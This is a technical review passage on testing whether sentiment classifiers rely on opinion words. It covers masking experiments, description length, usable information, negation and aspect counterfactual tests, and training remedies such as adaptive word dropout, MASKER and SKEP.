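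The remaining 2.9 points may come from a clue created by the masking. Annotators marked no expression in neutral sentences without an opinion, such as "We had lunch in that restaurant last week". With everything but the expression hidden, such a sentence becomes a row of placeholders, which the classifier can learn to label "neutral". Items with no marked expression make up 3.4% of the test items. If the ordinary classifier gets most of those wrong, this clue could explain nearly all of the 2.9 points. Removing distracting words may also have helped, especially with so few training sentences.

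Wagner and Foster conclude that the ordinary classifier doesn't make full use of the expressions. That seems right for sentences with conflicting opinions. But the ordinary classifier worked alone while the other had human help, so the 5.5-point difference overstates what better training on full text could achieve.

### Clues in the masks themselves

The same clue works in reverse when the expressions are masked. Neutral sentences contain none, so they stay intact, while most other sentences contain placeholders. Wagner and Foster attribute 3.1 points of the accuracy that remains after masking all the expressions to neutral items. They suspect that the classifiers learned to treat sentences without masks as neutral.

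If they are right, the words outside the expressions add only about half a point over no text, and the expressions account for more than 95% of what the sentence contributes. The true share is probably between that and 77%, because a classifier could also recognize "We had lunch" as neutral from its words. The LIME result is consistent with the suspicion. LIME selected a quarter of every sentence, including neutral ones, so the classifier could never use an intact sentence as a clue, and accuracy fell to the baseline.

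Placeholders also preserve the length of the text. Even the classifiers that saw only placeholders beat always answering "positive" by 3.5 points, using the domain, the aspect and the number of placeholders. The position of the masks might help too, since a long run of placeholders at the end of a sentence could indicate a complaint if unhappy customers write longer explanations.

Perez and colleagues checked for such clues on a different task, in which people had marked the words that showed whether one sentence followed from another. They replaced each marked word with an asterisk and every other word with an underscore, which left only the pattern of marked and unmarked words. Text with the unmarked words restored and the marked ones still hidden was hardly more useful than the pattern alone. Without this check, a reader might have credited the unmarked words with information that came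 from the placement of the masks.

Even with a fixed lexicon, the number of masks can differ between positive and negative reviews, so the tester should train another classifier on the pattern of masks alone and use its accuracy as the baseline. Masking a few random words in texts that contain no listed word would also prevent a classifier from using the absence of masks to predict the label.

### Adding noise to the training text only

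The words that remain after masking may predict the label only within one collection of reviews. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tested a similar idea in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They trained classifiers on damaged text and tested them on intact text, both film reviews and other kinds of writing.

The training set was 1,700 IMDb reviews that people had edited for an earlier study, changing only what was necessary to reverse the sentiment. The researchers treated the words the editors changed as the rationales. They replaced a growing share of the rationales with random words from the vocabulary and trained classifiers on the result, then did the same with the other words. They repeated each step five times. The test sets that weren't film reviews were half positive and half negative.

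The table compares BERT with a support vector machine (SVM), which here is a word-counting classifier that learns a weight for each word.

| Classifier and test texts | Intact training text | All rationales replaced | All other words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Yelp reviews | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| SVM, Amazon reviews | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
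| SVM, tweets | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| BERT, Amazon reviews | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| BERT, tweets | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |

With the rationales replaced by noise, the SVM still labeled 76.7% of film reviews correctly, but it was barely better than guessing on Yelp reviews. It had evidently learned patterns from film reviews, few of which applied to restaurants. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that word-counting classifiers treat "horror" as a negative word and "romance" as a positive one, although both are genres.

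This is clearer in a further test on the edited reviews, which reverse the opinion but keep the genre, plot and cast. The SVM trained without rationales got only 17.1% of these right, and BERT 31.8%. Scores this far below 50% mean that the classifiers were relying on the background, which still resembled that of reviews with the opposite label.

Kaushik and colleagues explain the shift with a small linear model. Let $x_1$ stand for the opinion in a text and $x_2$ for its background, such as genre. The label depends only on $x_1$, but a hidden common cause makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary together. Now add noise with variance $s$ to $x_1$. If every other variance and effect in the model is 1, their formulas for the best-fitting weights reduce to

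$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{s}{3 + 2s}.$$

Without noise, the opinion has a weight of 1 and the background 0. At $s = 3$, both weights are one third. As the noise grows without limit, the opinion's weight approaches 0 and the background's approaches one half. So noise in the real evidence can be enough to make a predictor rely on background that has no effect of its own. The researchers call the step from this model to actual reviews speculative.

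The model also suggests that noise in the background should make a classifier rely more on the opinion and help it on other kinds of text. The SVM gained 1.5 to 3.9 points outside film reviews, but BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp and 14.4 on Amazon when all the other words were replaced. One plausible reason is that BERT depends on words in context, so training it on isolated opinions among random words prepares it poorly for normal sentences.

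BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose from 83.7% to 85.4% when the researchers replaced 10% of the words outside the rationales. It rose more, to 88.3%, when they instead replaced 10% of the words that an automatic method had ranked as important. The benefit of a little noise may therefore have little to do with whether the replaced words are opinion or background.

Longformer, a transformer for long texts, trained on a different set of film reviews with human-marked rationales. Replacing all the rationales lowered its accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 62.2%, while replacing everything else lowered it to 84.7%. (The paper's main text calls the second change a gain of 3.9 points, but the full results show a loss of that size.)

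A classifier retrained on masked text may lose little accuracy even if the remaining words don't convey sentiment. It may have learned, for example, that horror films get bad reviews. Testing it on masked reviews of other products would show whether it relies on sentiment in the remaining words or only on patterns specific to the original collection.

### Description length

Accuracy after a full training run also doesn't measure how quickly a classifier learns. Classifiers trained on two kinds of words might reach the same final accuracy, one after 500 reviews and the other only after 10,000. Perez and colleagues measure this difference with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the texts.

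Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a stack of reviews, but only Alice has the labels. They start with identical models. Alice sends some labels, both of them train on what she has sent, and the improved model lets her send the next labels in fewer bits. If the model gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending it costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.15 bits at 90%, and 3.3 bits at 10%, when the model is confidently wrong. The total for $N$ labels is

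$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{n}(y_n \mid x_n),$$

where $p_n$ is the model trained on the labels sent before label $n$. A short total means that the texts make the labels easy to learn.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so the researchers sent the labels in nine blocks, starting with 64 examples and using up to 10,000 in total. For each block they used whichever of ten models gave the shortest code, so the result depended less on any one design. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

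To find out how useful a type of word is, they masked it throughout the data and measured the description length. They then masked the same share of words at random and subtracted that length. A positive difference means that the chosen words are more useful than random ones. On SST-2, the results were:

| Masked words | Difference from random masking |
| --- | --- |
| Adjectives | 1,959 bits longer |
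| All content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers) | 1,732 bits longer |
| Logical words, such as "not", "no", "all" and "more" | Longer |
| Causal words, such as "because" and "therefore" | Shorter |

Encoding 10,000 labels without any text would take about 10,000 bits, since positive and negative labels are nearly equally common. The 1,959 bits for adjectives are about a fifth of that. No other single part of speech in the study differed from random masking by as much as 600 bits. The result agrees with the losses that Talman and colleagues found after deleting adjectives, and it adds the random control that their study lacked.

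Adjectives alone score higher than content words, a group that includes them, because content words make up a large part of any sentence. A control that hides equally many random words therefore also hides many adjectives and does a lot of damage itself. For the same reason, the differences for separate word types can't be added up.

The positive result for logical words shows that "not" evidently carries some of the sentiment, which supports masking negators only in a second run. Neither sentence length alone nor fully masked text shortened the code for SST-2, so length is a minor worry on that dataset. Gendered words also carried information, which was less expected. Hiding masculine words, such as "he", lengthened the code more than hiding feminine ones, even though feminine words were more common and evenly spread between the labels. Masking opinion words therefore leaves some evidence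 that few people would want a sentiment classifier to use.

### Usable information

Description length depends on the order in which Alice sends the labels, which is one reason Perez and colleagues averaged over several random seeds. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, prefer a measure that in theory doesn't depend on order. It is the number of bits about the label that a given family of models, such as BERT, can extract from the text.

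They illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted review contains exactly as much information about its sentiment as the original, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decode it. BERT can't, so for BERT the information is there but unusable. If $V$ is the family of models, $X$ the text and $Y$ the label, the usable information is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

$H_V(Y)$ is the average log loss, in bits, of the best model in the family that is given no text, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the average log loss of the best model that is given the text. A tester estimates them by fine-tuning BERT twice, once with empty inputs and once with the real ones, and measuring each model's loss on held-out data. With two equally common labels, the first loss is 1 bit. If the second is 0.3 bits, the text contains 0.7 bits of information that BERT can use.

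The calculation also works for a single review. If the model without text gives the right label a probability of 50% and the model with text gives it 90%, the review contributes about 0.85 bits. If the model with text gives it only 10%, the review contributes about −2.3 bits, which means the text made the prediction worse. Sorting masked reviews by this figure is a quick way to find those whose remaining words mislead the model.

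Changing a text can increase its usable information, as decryption does. This could explain the results on the restaurant and laptop reviews. An annotator who uses the named aspect to pick out "leaves much to be desired" in a sentence adds no information that an ideal reader couldn't have worked out, but makes the opinion easier for BERT to use. A classifier can therefore score higher on masked text than on full text.

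When Ethayarajh and colleagues overtrained models on sentence pairs, usable information fell well before accuracy did, because the models became less certain of correct labels before they started choosing wrong ones. A tester should therefore stop training when loss on the development set is lowest.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure to test how much information a short list of words carries in a dataset of social media posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full posts held 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information. When they kept only the words on a list of 50 potentially offensive terms, mostly slurs, 0.490 bits remained, 68% of the total. They worry that a model can do well on such data by matching a few words, yet miss hate speech that contains none of them.

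They then tested whether the 50 words were merely a sign of negative sentiment. A program rated each post as positive, neutral or negative. When this rating was already known, the words still added 0.482 bits of information about the label, nearly all of their original 0.490. In this dataset, the words predicted the label almost independently of the sentiment rating.

Posts without the 50 words may hold more than the remaining 0.234 bits, because the rest of a post can repeat information that a slur also carries, just as "I'd watch it again" repeats the sentiment of "superb". A tester with an opinion lexicon should measure both the listed words alone and the text without them. The two figures may well add up to more than the information in the full text.

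## Telling proper use of opinion words from neglect of context

With "superb" masked in "The film was superb", neither a classifier nor a person can do more than guess the sentiment. A large drop therefore doesn't show by itself that a classifier uses a shortcut. It can even be a sign that the classifier handles context well.

### Why the better classifier can lose more

A hypothetical test set has 100 short reviews, half of them positive, with one opinion word each. In 90 of them the word has its usual meaning, and in the other 10 the context reverses it, as in "not superb". A classifier that uses only the opinion word gets 90 right, and one that also uses the context gets all 100. If the opinion words are masked and the remaining text gives no hint of the label, both classifiers fall to about 50%. The drop is therefore larger for the classifier that uses context (50 points) than for the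 one that ignores it (40 points). A matched random control wouldn't help, because it leaves both the opinion words and the negators visible.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of cue. A director's name, such as "Spielberg", may predict positive reviews, but replacing it with another name doesn't change the sentiment. In a task about contradictions, a negation word is necessary for working out the label but not sufficient, because the label also depends on the rest of the text.

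An opinion word in a short review is necessary but not sufficient for judging the review's sentiment. A large drop in performance from masking directors' names would be good evidence of a shortcut, but a drop from masking "superb" only shows that the classifier depends on the word. To find out whether "superb" is sufficient for the classifier's prediction, the tester has to leave the word in place and change its context.

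*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a stricter view, held by some researchers, that every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious, including the one between "superb" and "positive". It seems more useful here to call a correlation spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, because relying on "superb" would then not count as a flaw in a classifier.

The paper also points out that, on either view, a classifier isn't competent if it does well only because negation is rare in its data. In the example above, the classifier that ignores context is 90% accurate when a tenth of the reviews reverse their opinion word. If that share rose to 30%, its accuracy would fall to 70%.

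### What people can do with masked reviews

One way to judge a classifier's drop in accuracy after masking is to compare it with people's drop on the same texts. If people fall from 96% to 78%, a classifier's fall from 94% to 76% is not unusual. If people still score 90% on the masked reviews, the classifier is failing to use evidence in the remaining words.

People could probably still judge the sentiment of full reviews fairly well with the opinion words masked. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024), human annotators and several language models tried to remove the sentiment from Amazon reviews. A sentiment classifier was still right on about 75.7% of GPT-4's best versions, and it did about as well on the human versions. Masking a list of words should usually leave more sentiment behind than these deliberate attempts to remove all of it. The study measured a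 classifier's accuracy, though, and human readers might score higher or lower.

People also make mistakes on unmasked text. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), paid online workers guessed which category of emotion a writer had chosen for a short post. They scored 0.383 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below a trained model's 0.395. Choosing between positive and negative is easier, but a study that uses people as a baseline still needs to test them on normal reviews as well as masked ones.

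The same group of people should label the normal reviews, the masked reviews and the matched random control. The tester can then compute an excess drop for people with the formula used for the classifier. Nobody should see two versions of the same review, because a reader who remembers the original can fill in the masked words. Readers should always choose a label, as the classifier does, and mark their guesses. The baseline should be the average accuracy of individual readers, since a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. With 300 reviews and one reader for each, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

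A tester can check every mask by hand in a sample of this size. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) describes a rule that could help. It masks emotion words only where writers describe their own feelings, so it masks "angry" in "I have felt extremely angry" but leaves "sad" in "I feel he was sad". In film reviews, a similar rule would distinguish a viewer's disappointment from a character's sadness. The researchers still had to review the posts manually because the automatic rules missed some cases.

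A human baseline shows how much the other words reveal about sentiment, but finding out whether the classifier ignores "not" requires a different test.

### Keeping the word and changing its context

The two examples in each pair below have the same opinion words but different correct labels. The last column gives the total from a simple rule that adds 1 for each positive word and subtracts 1 for each negative one.

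| What changes | First version (positive) | Second version (negative) | Word count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | The plot is clever. | The plot is not clever. | +1 for both |
| "But" clause | The film is slow but charming. | The film is charming but slow. | 0 for both |
| Hypothetical | The food was excellent. | At that price, the food should have been excellent. | +1 for both |
| Aspect | Friendly staff, dirty rooms. (Asked about the staff) | Friendly staff, dirty rooms. (Asked about the rooms) | 0 for both |

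The counting rule gives both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one right in every pair. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing. Scoring a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right is more revealing, because the counting rule then scores 0% and random guessing scores 25%.

The test also needs sentences where the context changes but the label doesn't. "I couldn't look away, and the plot is clever" contains a negator and is still positive. A classifier that switches its answer at every negator would pass the negation pair in the table but fail on this sentence.

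People should label the changed sentences without seeing the originals, because reversing the original label isn't always right. "The film isn't superb" could be mild criticism, or it could come from someone who quite liked the film.

### Sentences that four classifiers got wrong

*Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (Barnes and colleagues, 2019) shows how often these patterns occur among real errors. The researchers trained four classifiers, ranging from a word-counting model to BERT, on six collections of sentences from news, social media and reviews of films, hotels and products. They collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four classifiers got wrong and removed 277 that had incorrect labels, leaving 836.

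They then sorted the errors by type, and a sentence could belong to several types. They counted 185 sentences with mixed opinions, 97 with negation, 58 with sarcasm or irony, and 38 with modality, which includes hypothetical statements. These counts appear to include the mislabeled sentences. Nearly a third of the sentences with mixed opinions had a "but" clause. Negation, concessions and unrealized expectations also caused trouble in the word-erasure experiments described earlier.

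The counts aren't error rates, since a type may be frequent among the errors simply because it is frequent in the data. The selection also leaves out every sentence that BERT got right and the word-counting model got wrong, which is where the benefit of using context would be easiest to see.

The most useful result comes from comparing correctly and incorrectly classified sentences that contain a negator. The negation didn't apply to the opinion in 80% of the correct ones, compared with only 25% of the incorrect ones. The distance between the negator and the opinion word hardly differed, at 2.5 words in the correct sentences and 2.7 in the incorrect ones.

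Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negation. If a classifier ignored all of it and made no other mistakes, the two shares would be 100% and 0%, so these classifiers evidently used some negators. The comparison also shows that accuracy on all sentences containing "not" is a poor test, because many of those sentences can be classified correctly without understanding negation.

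### Opinions about a different aspect

In ordinary aspect-level test data, a classifier can do well without working out which opinion belongs to which aspect. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that all aspects in the sentence had the same sentiment in about 80% of the restaurant examples and 84% of the laptop examples from the SemEval 2014 reviews. On the restaurant reviews, BERT scored 83.0% when given the aspect and 80.6% without it.

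To separate the two abilities, the researchers wrote a program that changed the reviews in three ways. Two native speakers accepted more than 92% of the changed reviews as fluent and corrected the rest. A common error was a wrong antonym, such as turning a "light" laptop into a "dark" one. The table shows accuracy on the restaurant reviews before and after each change. In its examples, the aspect is "burgers".

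| Change | Example | BERT | BERT without the aspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the opinion of the aspect | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | 90.1% → 63.0% | 89.6% → 44.8% |
| Reverse the other opinions | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | 91.4% → 83.3% | 89.9% → 57.2% |
| Add opposite opinions | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | 83.0% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 30.9% |
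| Original and all variants must be right | | 83.0% → 54.8% | 80.6% → 10.9% |

The bottom row uses a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of four versions, with independent errors, would score 66% on this measure. The fall to 54.8% therefore overstates how much harder the new sentences are. The comparison between the two versions of BERT is more informative, because they were almost equally accurate on the original data but 44 points apart on the strict measure.

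BERT lost the most accuracy when the opinion about the aspect itself changed, because it depended too little on the relevant opinion word. When a word like "tasty" changed to one like "terrible", BERT often failed to update its label, probably because the other opinions in the sentence still matched the old one.

A masking test that hid only "tasty" could miss this fault, since "crispy" would still lead the classifier to the right answer. A small drop therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is sound.

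### Negation tests up to GPT-5

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on small changes to SST-2 sentences. GPT-4o made the changes, and online annotators checked that the new sentences were fluent and followed the instructions. For the negation test, annotators also labeled the new sentences without knowing the original labels, and the researchers removed any sentence that the annotators judged neutral.

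Negation changed the true label in only 53% of cases. One reason is that the test includes partial negation, with words like "seldom", and double negation, as in "not unafraid".

The study's score, called unrobustness, is the percentage of pairs in which a model is right on one version and wrong on the other. If $o_i$ is 1 when the model is right on original sentence $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, and $m_i$ is the same for the changed sentence, then

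$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i - o_i|.$$

Suppose a classifier labeled every original correctly and then ignored every negation. It would be wrong on the 53% of sentences whose label had changed, so $U$ would be 53. If it switched its answer every time instead, $U$ would be 47. These two figures make the results easier to interpret:

| Model | Negation | Added opinion word | Average over all 17 tests |
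| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 22.9 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| T5 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.4 |

All eight models did much better than either simple rule, so none ignores negation entirely. Negation still lowered scores more than most other changes did. Misspellings, for example, did not change GPT-5's score.

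The advantage of the larger models is uncertain. The negation percentages are based on 96 sentences. BERT had 22 unstable pairs (95% interval 16% to 32%) and GPT-5 had 16 (11% to 25%). Telling GPT-5 that the text had been altered in this way did not change its negation score.

Some of GPT-5's 16 cases may be disputes about the label, since the annotators agreed only moderately on the negated sentences (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Someone should read those cases before calling them failures. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5 and may do better.

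The results for added opinion words need to be interpreted more cautiously. This test inserts a word or phrase that expresses a judgment, such as changing "She turns her down" to "She coldly turns her down". In a sentence with mixed opinions, an extra criticism could change the true label from positive to negative. Otmakhova and colleagues report how often the true label changes for negation but not for this test, so it is unclear how many true labels changed here.

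A smaller study shows the risk of not checking the labels. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on about 200 short reviews. Metamorphic testing means changing an input and checking whether the output changes as expected. Replacing words with synonyms never changed the predicted label, but inserting a negation switched it in only 28.5% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to understand negation.

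That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers assumed that every insertion reversed the sentiment and didn't ask people to confirm it. If their negations worked like those in *FLUKE*, a perfect classifier would switch its label only about half the time.

Some of the insertions are ungrammatical, such as "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". DistilBERT changed its label for this sentence from negative to positive, which looks more like overreacting to "not" than neglecting it. The study lists this as a violation, although the test was supposed to count a changed label as correct. The 28.5% may still reflect a real weakness, but the size of that weakness is unknown.

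### Texts that convey feeling without emotion words

The opposite approach is to write texts without the telling words from the start. Two studies from 2026 do this for emotion. The earlier one, described above, found that probes could separate emotional vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly in six language models, and could tell eight emotions apart slightly less well.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) enlarged the collection to 480 texts. They include 192 emotional vignettes, each paired with a neutral version that has the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one vignette, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the father looks over the same papers, and the fund has grown by four percent.

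VADER, the word list for social media, gave the emotional and neutral texts significantly different scores. None of the 441 strongly scored words it matched was the name of an emotion, so the difference came from words that described the situation, such as "died", "death", "block" and "hand".

Those words were a poor indicator of the feeling. On a scale from −1 to +1, the median score was −0.45 for stories of amazement and −0.19 for admiration, but slightly above zero for rage and grief. By Keeman's count, the scores had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions.

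In a masking test, these words would be false hits. A tester who used VADER's list would mask "died" in an account of a death, hiding a word that reports the event itself.

Keeman also tried a transformer fine-tuned to recognize emotions in Reddit comments. It gave the emotional vignettes an average probability of 44% of being emotional, compared with 24% for their neutral partners. But it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of the vignettes, while guessing among its seven labels would have given about 14%. It named the right emotion in 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. For most of the eight emotions, it leaned toward "disgust". Only four of the eight are clearly negative, so some of its mistakes would also be mistakes about sentiment.

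### From emotion inside a model to its sentiment labels

The near-perfect probe results and the 5.2% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Keeman trained the probes on the vignettes themselves, using the internal activations of models with at least a billion parameters. The 5.2% comes from the outputs of the emotion classifier, a smaller model trained on Reddit comments. The gap could come from the models, the training data, or the difference between encoding information and using it.

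Better evidence that a model uses the information comes from copying activations from one text's run into another's and checking whether the answer changes. On vignettes without emotion words, this moved the named emotion toward that of the source text in 45% to 63% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 12.5% by chance. On texts with emotion words, it did so in 75% to 88% of attempts. So the models appear to use what they infer from the situation, at least when a prompt asks them to name an emotion.

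This may be harder for small models. In a Llama model with about one billion parameters, disabling one attention layer lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. No single layer was as important in the larger models.

None of this directly measures sentiment classification, because an emotion in a text isn't the same as an opinion of a product. Someone who writes "I cried through the last hour and then bought the soundtrack" probably liked the film, so a model could detect the sadness and still assign the wrong sentiment label.

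The vignettes also come from one psychologist, and no independent panel has confirmed which emotions people see in them. Keeman cites earlier work in which people recognized the intended emotion in similar texts more than 80% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to the new texts.

To support a claim about sentiment labels, a tester would need to score the classifier on matched reviews without opinion words. One pair could be "We left before the interval" and "We stayed until the last of the credits". A high score would show that the classifier can infer an opinion from what people did. It could still mislabel "The plot is not clever", so the tester would need to run the negation and aspect tests too.

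## Training classifiers to depend less on single words

A classifier that fails the negation or aspect tests may do better if it is trained differently. Most remedies hide, replace or reverse important words in the training text, so that one word like "superb" no longer determines the label by itself. Developers need to check these remedies on test data where memorized words help little, which ordinary test sets rarely provide.

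### Test reviews with unfamiliar key phrases

When developers divide reviews at random, the same telling phrases end up in the training and test sets. A classifier that has memorized "fantastic movie" then gets credit for recognizing it again. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, built a harder division in four steps:

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier on all the reviews, using phrases of one to five words, and pick the phrases that point most strongly to each label. They started with 1,500 per label on IMDb.
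2. For each label, draw a graph with a dot for every review and every chosen phrase, and a line from each phrase to the reviews that contain it.
3. Find the connected groups of dots. Reviews in the largest group become the training set, and all the others become the test set.
4. If the test set is too small, start again with fewer phrases.

Suppose reviews 1 and 2 both contain "fantastic movie", and reviews 2 and 3 both contain "absolutely amazing". All three belong to one group, although reviews 1 and 3 have no phrase in common. Review 4, whose only chosen phrase is "outstanding performance", forms a separate group. No phrase chosen for a label can occur on both sides of the division, because sharing it would have put the reviews in the same group, but most ordinary words still occur on both sides.

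On IMDb, a bidirectional LSTM fell from 91.4% accuracy on the ordinary split to 83.1% on the hard one. Logistic regression, a word-counting method, fell further, from 90.5% to 80.6%. On a larger IMDb collection with five labels, the LSTM fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. (The paper prints that gap as 18.9 points, but its own figures give 15.9.)

Some of the drop may have nothing to do with memorized phrases. A review that contains none of the chosen phrases has no connections, so these rules put it in the test set. Such reviews may be hard for any classifier to label.

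### Replacing or dropping influential words

Sachan and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they used a simple classifier to find keywords, this time using only the training set. They then replaced one randomly chosen word in each keyword phrase with a placeholder. The network receives a new random vector each time the placeholder occurs, so it can't learn a fixed meaning for the placeholder and has to use the surrounding words.

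The second remedy, adaptive word dropout, needs no keyword list. During training, the program tracks how sensitive the network's error is to each word's vector. If $A(w)$ is the running average of that sensitivity for word $w$, the program drops the word with probability

$$P(w) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{t}{A(w)}},$$

where $t$ is a small constant such as 0.001. A word with an average of 0.004 disappears half the time, and one with an average of 0.1 disappears 90% of the time.

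| Bidirectional LSTM on IMDb | Ordinary split | Hard split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training | 91.4% | 83.1% |
| Keywords replaced with random vectors | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| Adaptive word dropout | 91.2% | 86.0% |

Replacing keywords lowers the score on the ordinary split by 1.7 points and raises it on the hard split by only 1.0, which is a poor trade for most uses. Adaptive dropout raises the hard-split score by 2.9 points and lowers the ordinary one by only 0.2, but still leaves a gap of 5.2 points between the splits. The researchers also added a second, general dropout to the word vectors in that version, so targeting influential words may not account for the whole gain. A comparison that dropped the same number of words at random would have helped isolate the effect of targeting.

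They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network to represent training and test reviews so similarly that a second network can't distinguish them. It lowered accuracy on the hard split to 82.2%.

### MASKER's two extra losses

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) apply a similar idea to BERT and related models in *MASKER*. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way and select the words it gives the most attention, ten for each label. They then fine-tune a new model with two additions to the usual training loss.

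The first addition hides each keyword in a text with a probability of 50% and asks the model to restore it from the other words. The second keeps the keywords and hides each of the other words with a probability of 90%. The model is then penalized for any answer other than equal probabilities for all labels. In symbols, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{restore}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{unsure}},$$

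with $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$ in the sentiment experiments, so the ordinary loss still dominates.

The gains appear when the model is tested on a different kind of review from the one it was trained on. The table compares plain BERT, the full method, and a simpler version that uses random words instead of the keywords and has only the second loss. "Food" is a collection of food reviews.

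| Trained on → tested on | Plain BERT | Random words | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food → SST-2 | 67.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Food → IMDb | 77.3% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| SST-2 → Food | 87.6% | 85.9% | 89.2% |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 85.7% | 87.2% | 88.4% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 85.9% | 86.8% | 88.0% |
| IMDb → Food | 92.9% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The two largest gains hardly depend on finding the right keywords. When the model was trained on Food and tested on SST-2, choosing words at random produced 11.9 of the 12.4 points gained. (The paper's text describes that gain as a rise from 75.6%, but 75.6% is the score of a partial version of the method.) Choosing the words by attention makes the benefit more consistent, since random words did worse than plain BERT in two of the six rows. On reviews of the kind the model was trained on, the full method changed BERT's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.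 Training took about twice as many passes through the data.

The second loss looks questionable for sentiment. It trains the model to give an uncertain prediction for a text in which only "superb" is visible, although a person would reasonably call that text positive. In practice, the model seems to have come to rely more on opinion words. When Moon and colleagues listed the words that received the most attention after training on food reviews, plain BERT's list included "moonlight" and MASKER's included "astonishing". Attention is weak evidence of dependence, as RuBERT's treatment of "cool" showed, but one would expect a better score on film reviews if the model had stopped using words peculiar to food.

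### Hiding opinion words to teach more about them

Two other methods also hide opinion words during training, but to make a model better at using those words. In *SKEP*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary pre-training puts too little emphasis on sentiment, because it hides words at random and most words express no opinion. They continued RoBERTa's pre-training on the text of Amazon reviews, without the labels.

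Their program starts with 46 seed words and labels another word positive if it appears with the positive seeds more than with the negative ones. It then hides mostly opinion words. The model has to restore each hidden word, classify it as positive or negative, and recover pairs such as a product feature and the opinion about it.

| Pre-training added to RoBERTa | SST-2 | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
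| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.2% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
| Random words hidden | 95.6% | 78.9% | 85.8% |
| Mostly opinion words hidden | 96.4% | 80.1% | 86.9% |
| Opinion words, with all three exercises | 96.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% |

The second row is a proper control because it uses the same Amazon text. Hiding opinion words added 0.8 to 1.2 points over this control, and the other two exercises added roughly another 0.5 to 1.2.

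*eMLM* (Sosea and Caragea, 2021) made a smaller change to BERT's original pre-training. It hid emotion words from the NRC lexicon half the time and lowered the rate for other words to keep the overall share at 15%. In a 14-word sentence with two emotion words, each of the other twelve is hidden with probability (14 × 0.15 − 2 × 0.5)/12, or about 9%. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 92.2 to 93.1 on SST-2. Hiding emotion words 90% of the time lowered it to 91.1.

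Sosea and Caragea also ran a small masking test on the five-label version of the film-review sentences. Erasing one emotion word (or a random word, if there was none) turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8% of cases with ordinary BERT and 5.4% with the new version. They attribute the lower rate to the new version's practice in predicting emotion words, which is plausible. The same practice is half of MASKER, and it helps whether the developer wants to strengthen or weaken the influence of opinion words.

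A smaller drop after training of this kind may therefore mean only that the classifier guesses the hidden words better.

### Edited reviews with reversed labels

Developers can also train the classifier on pairs of reviews that differ only in the opinion they express, instead of hiding words. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews while changing as little as possible. Later researchers used these edited reviews to test the effect of noise in rationales.

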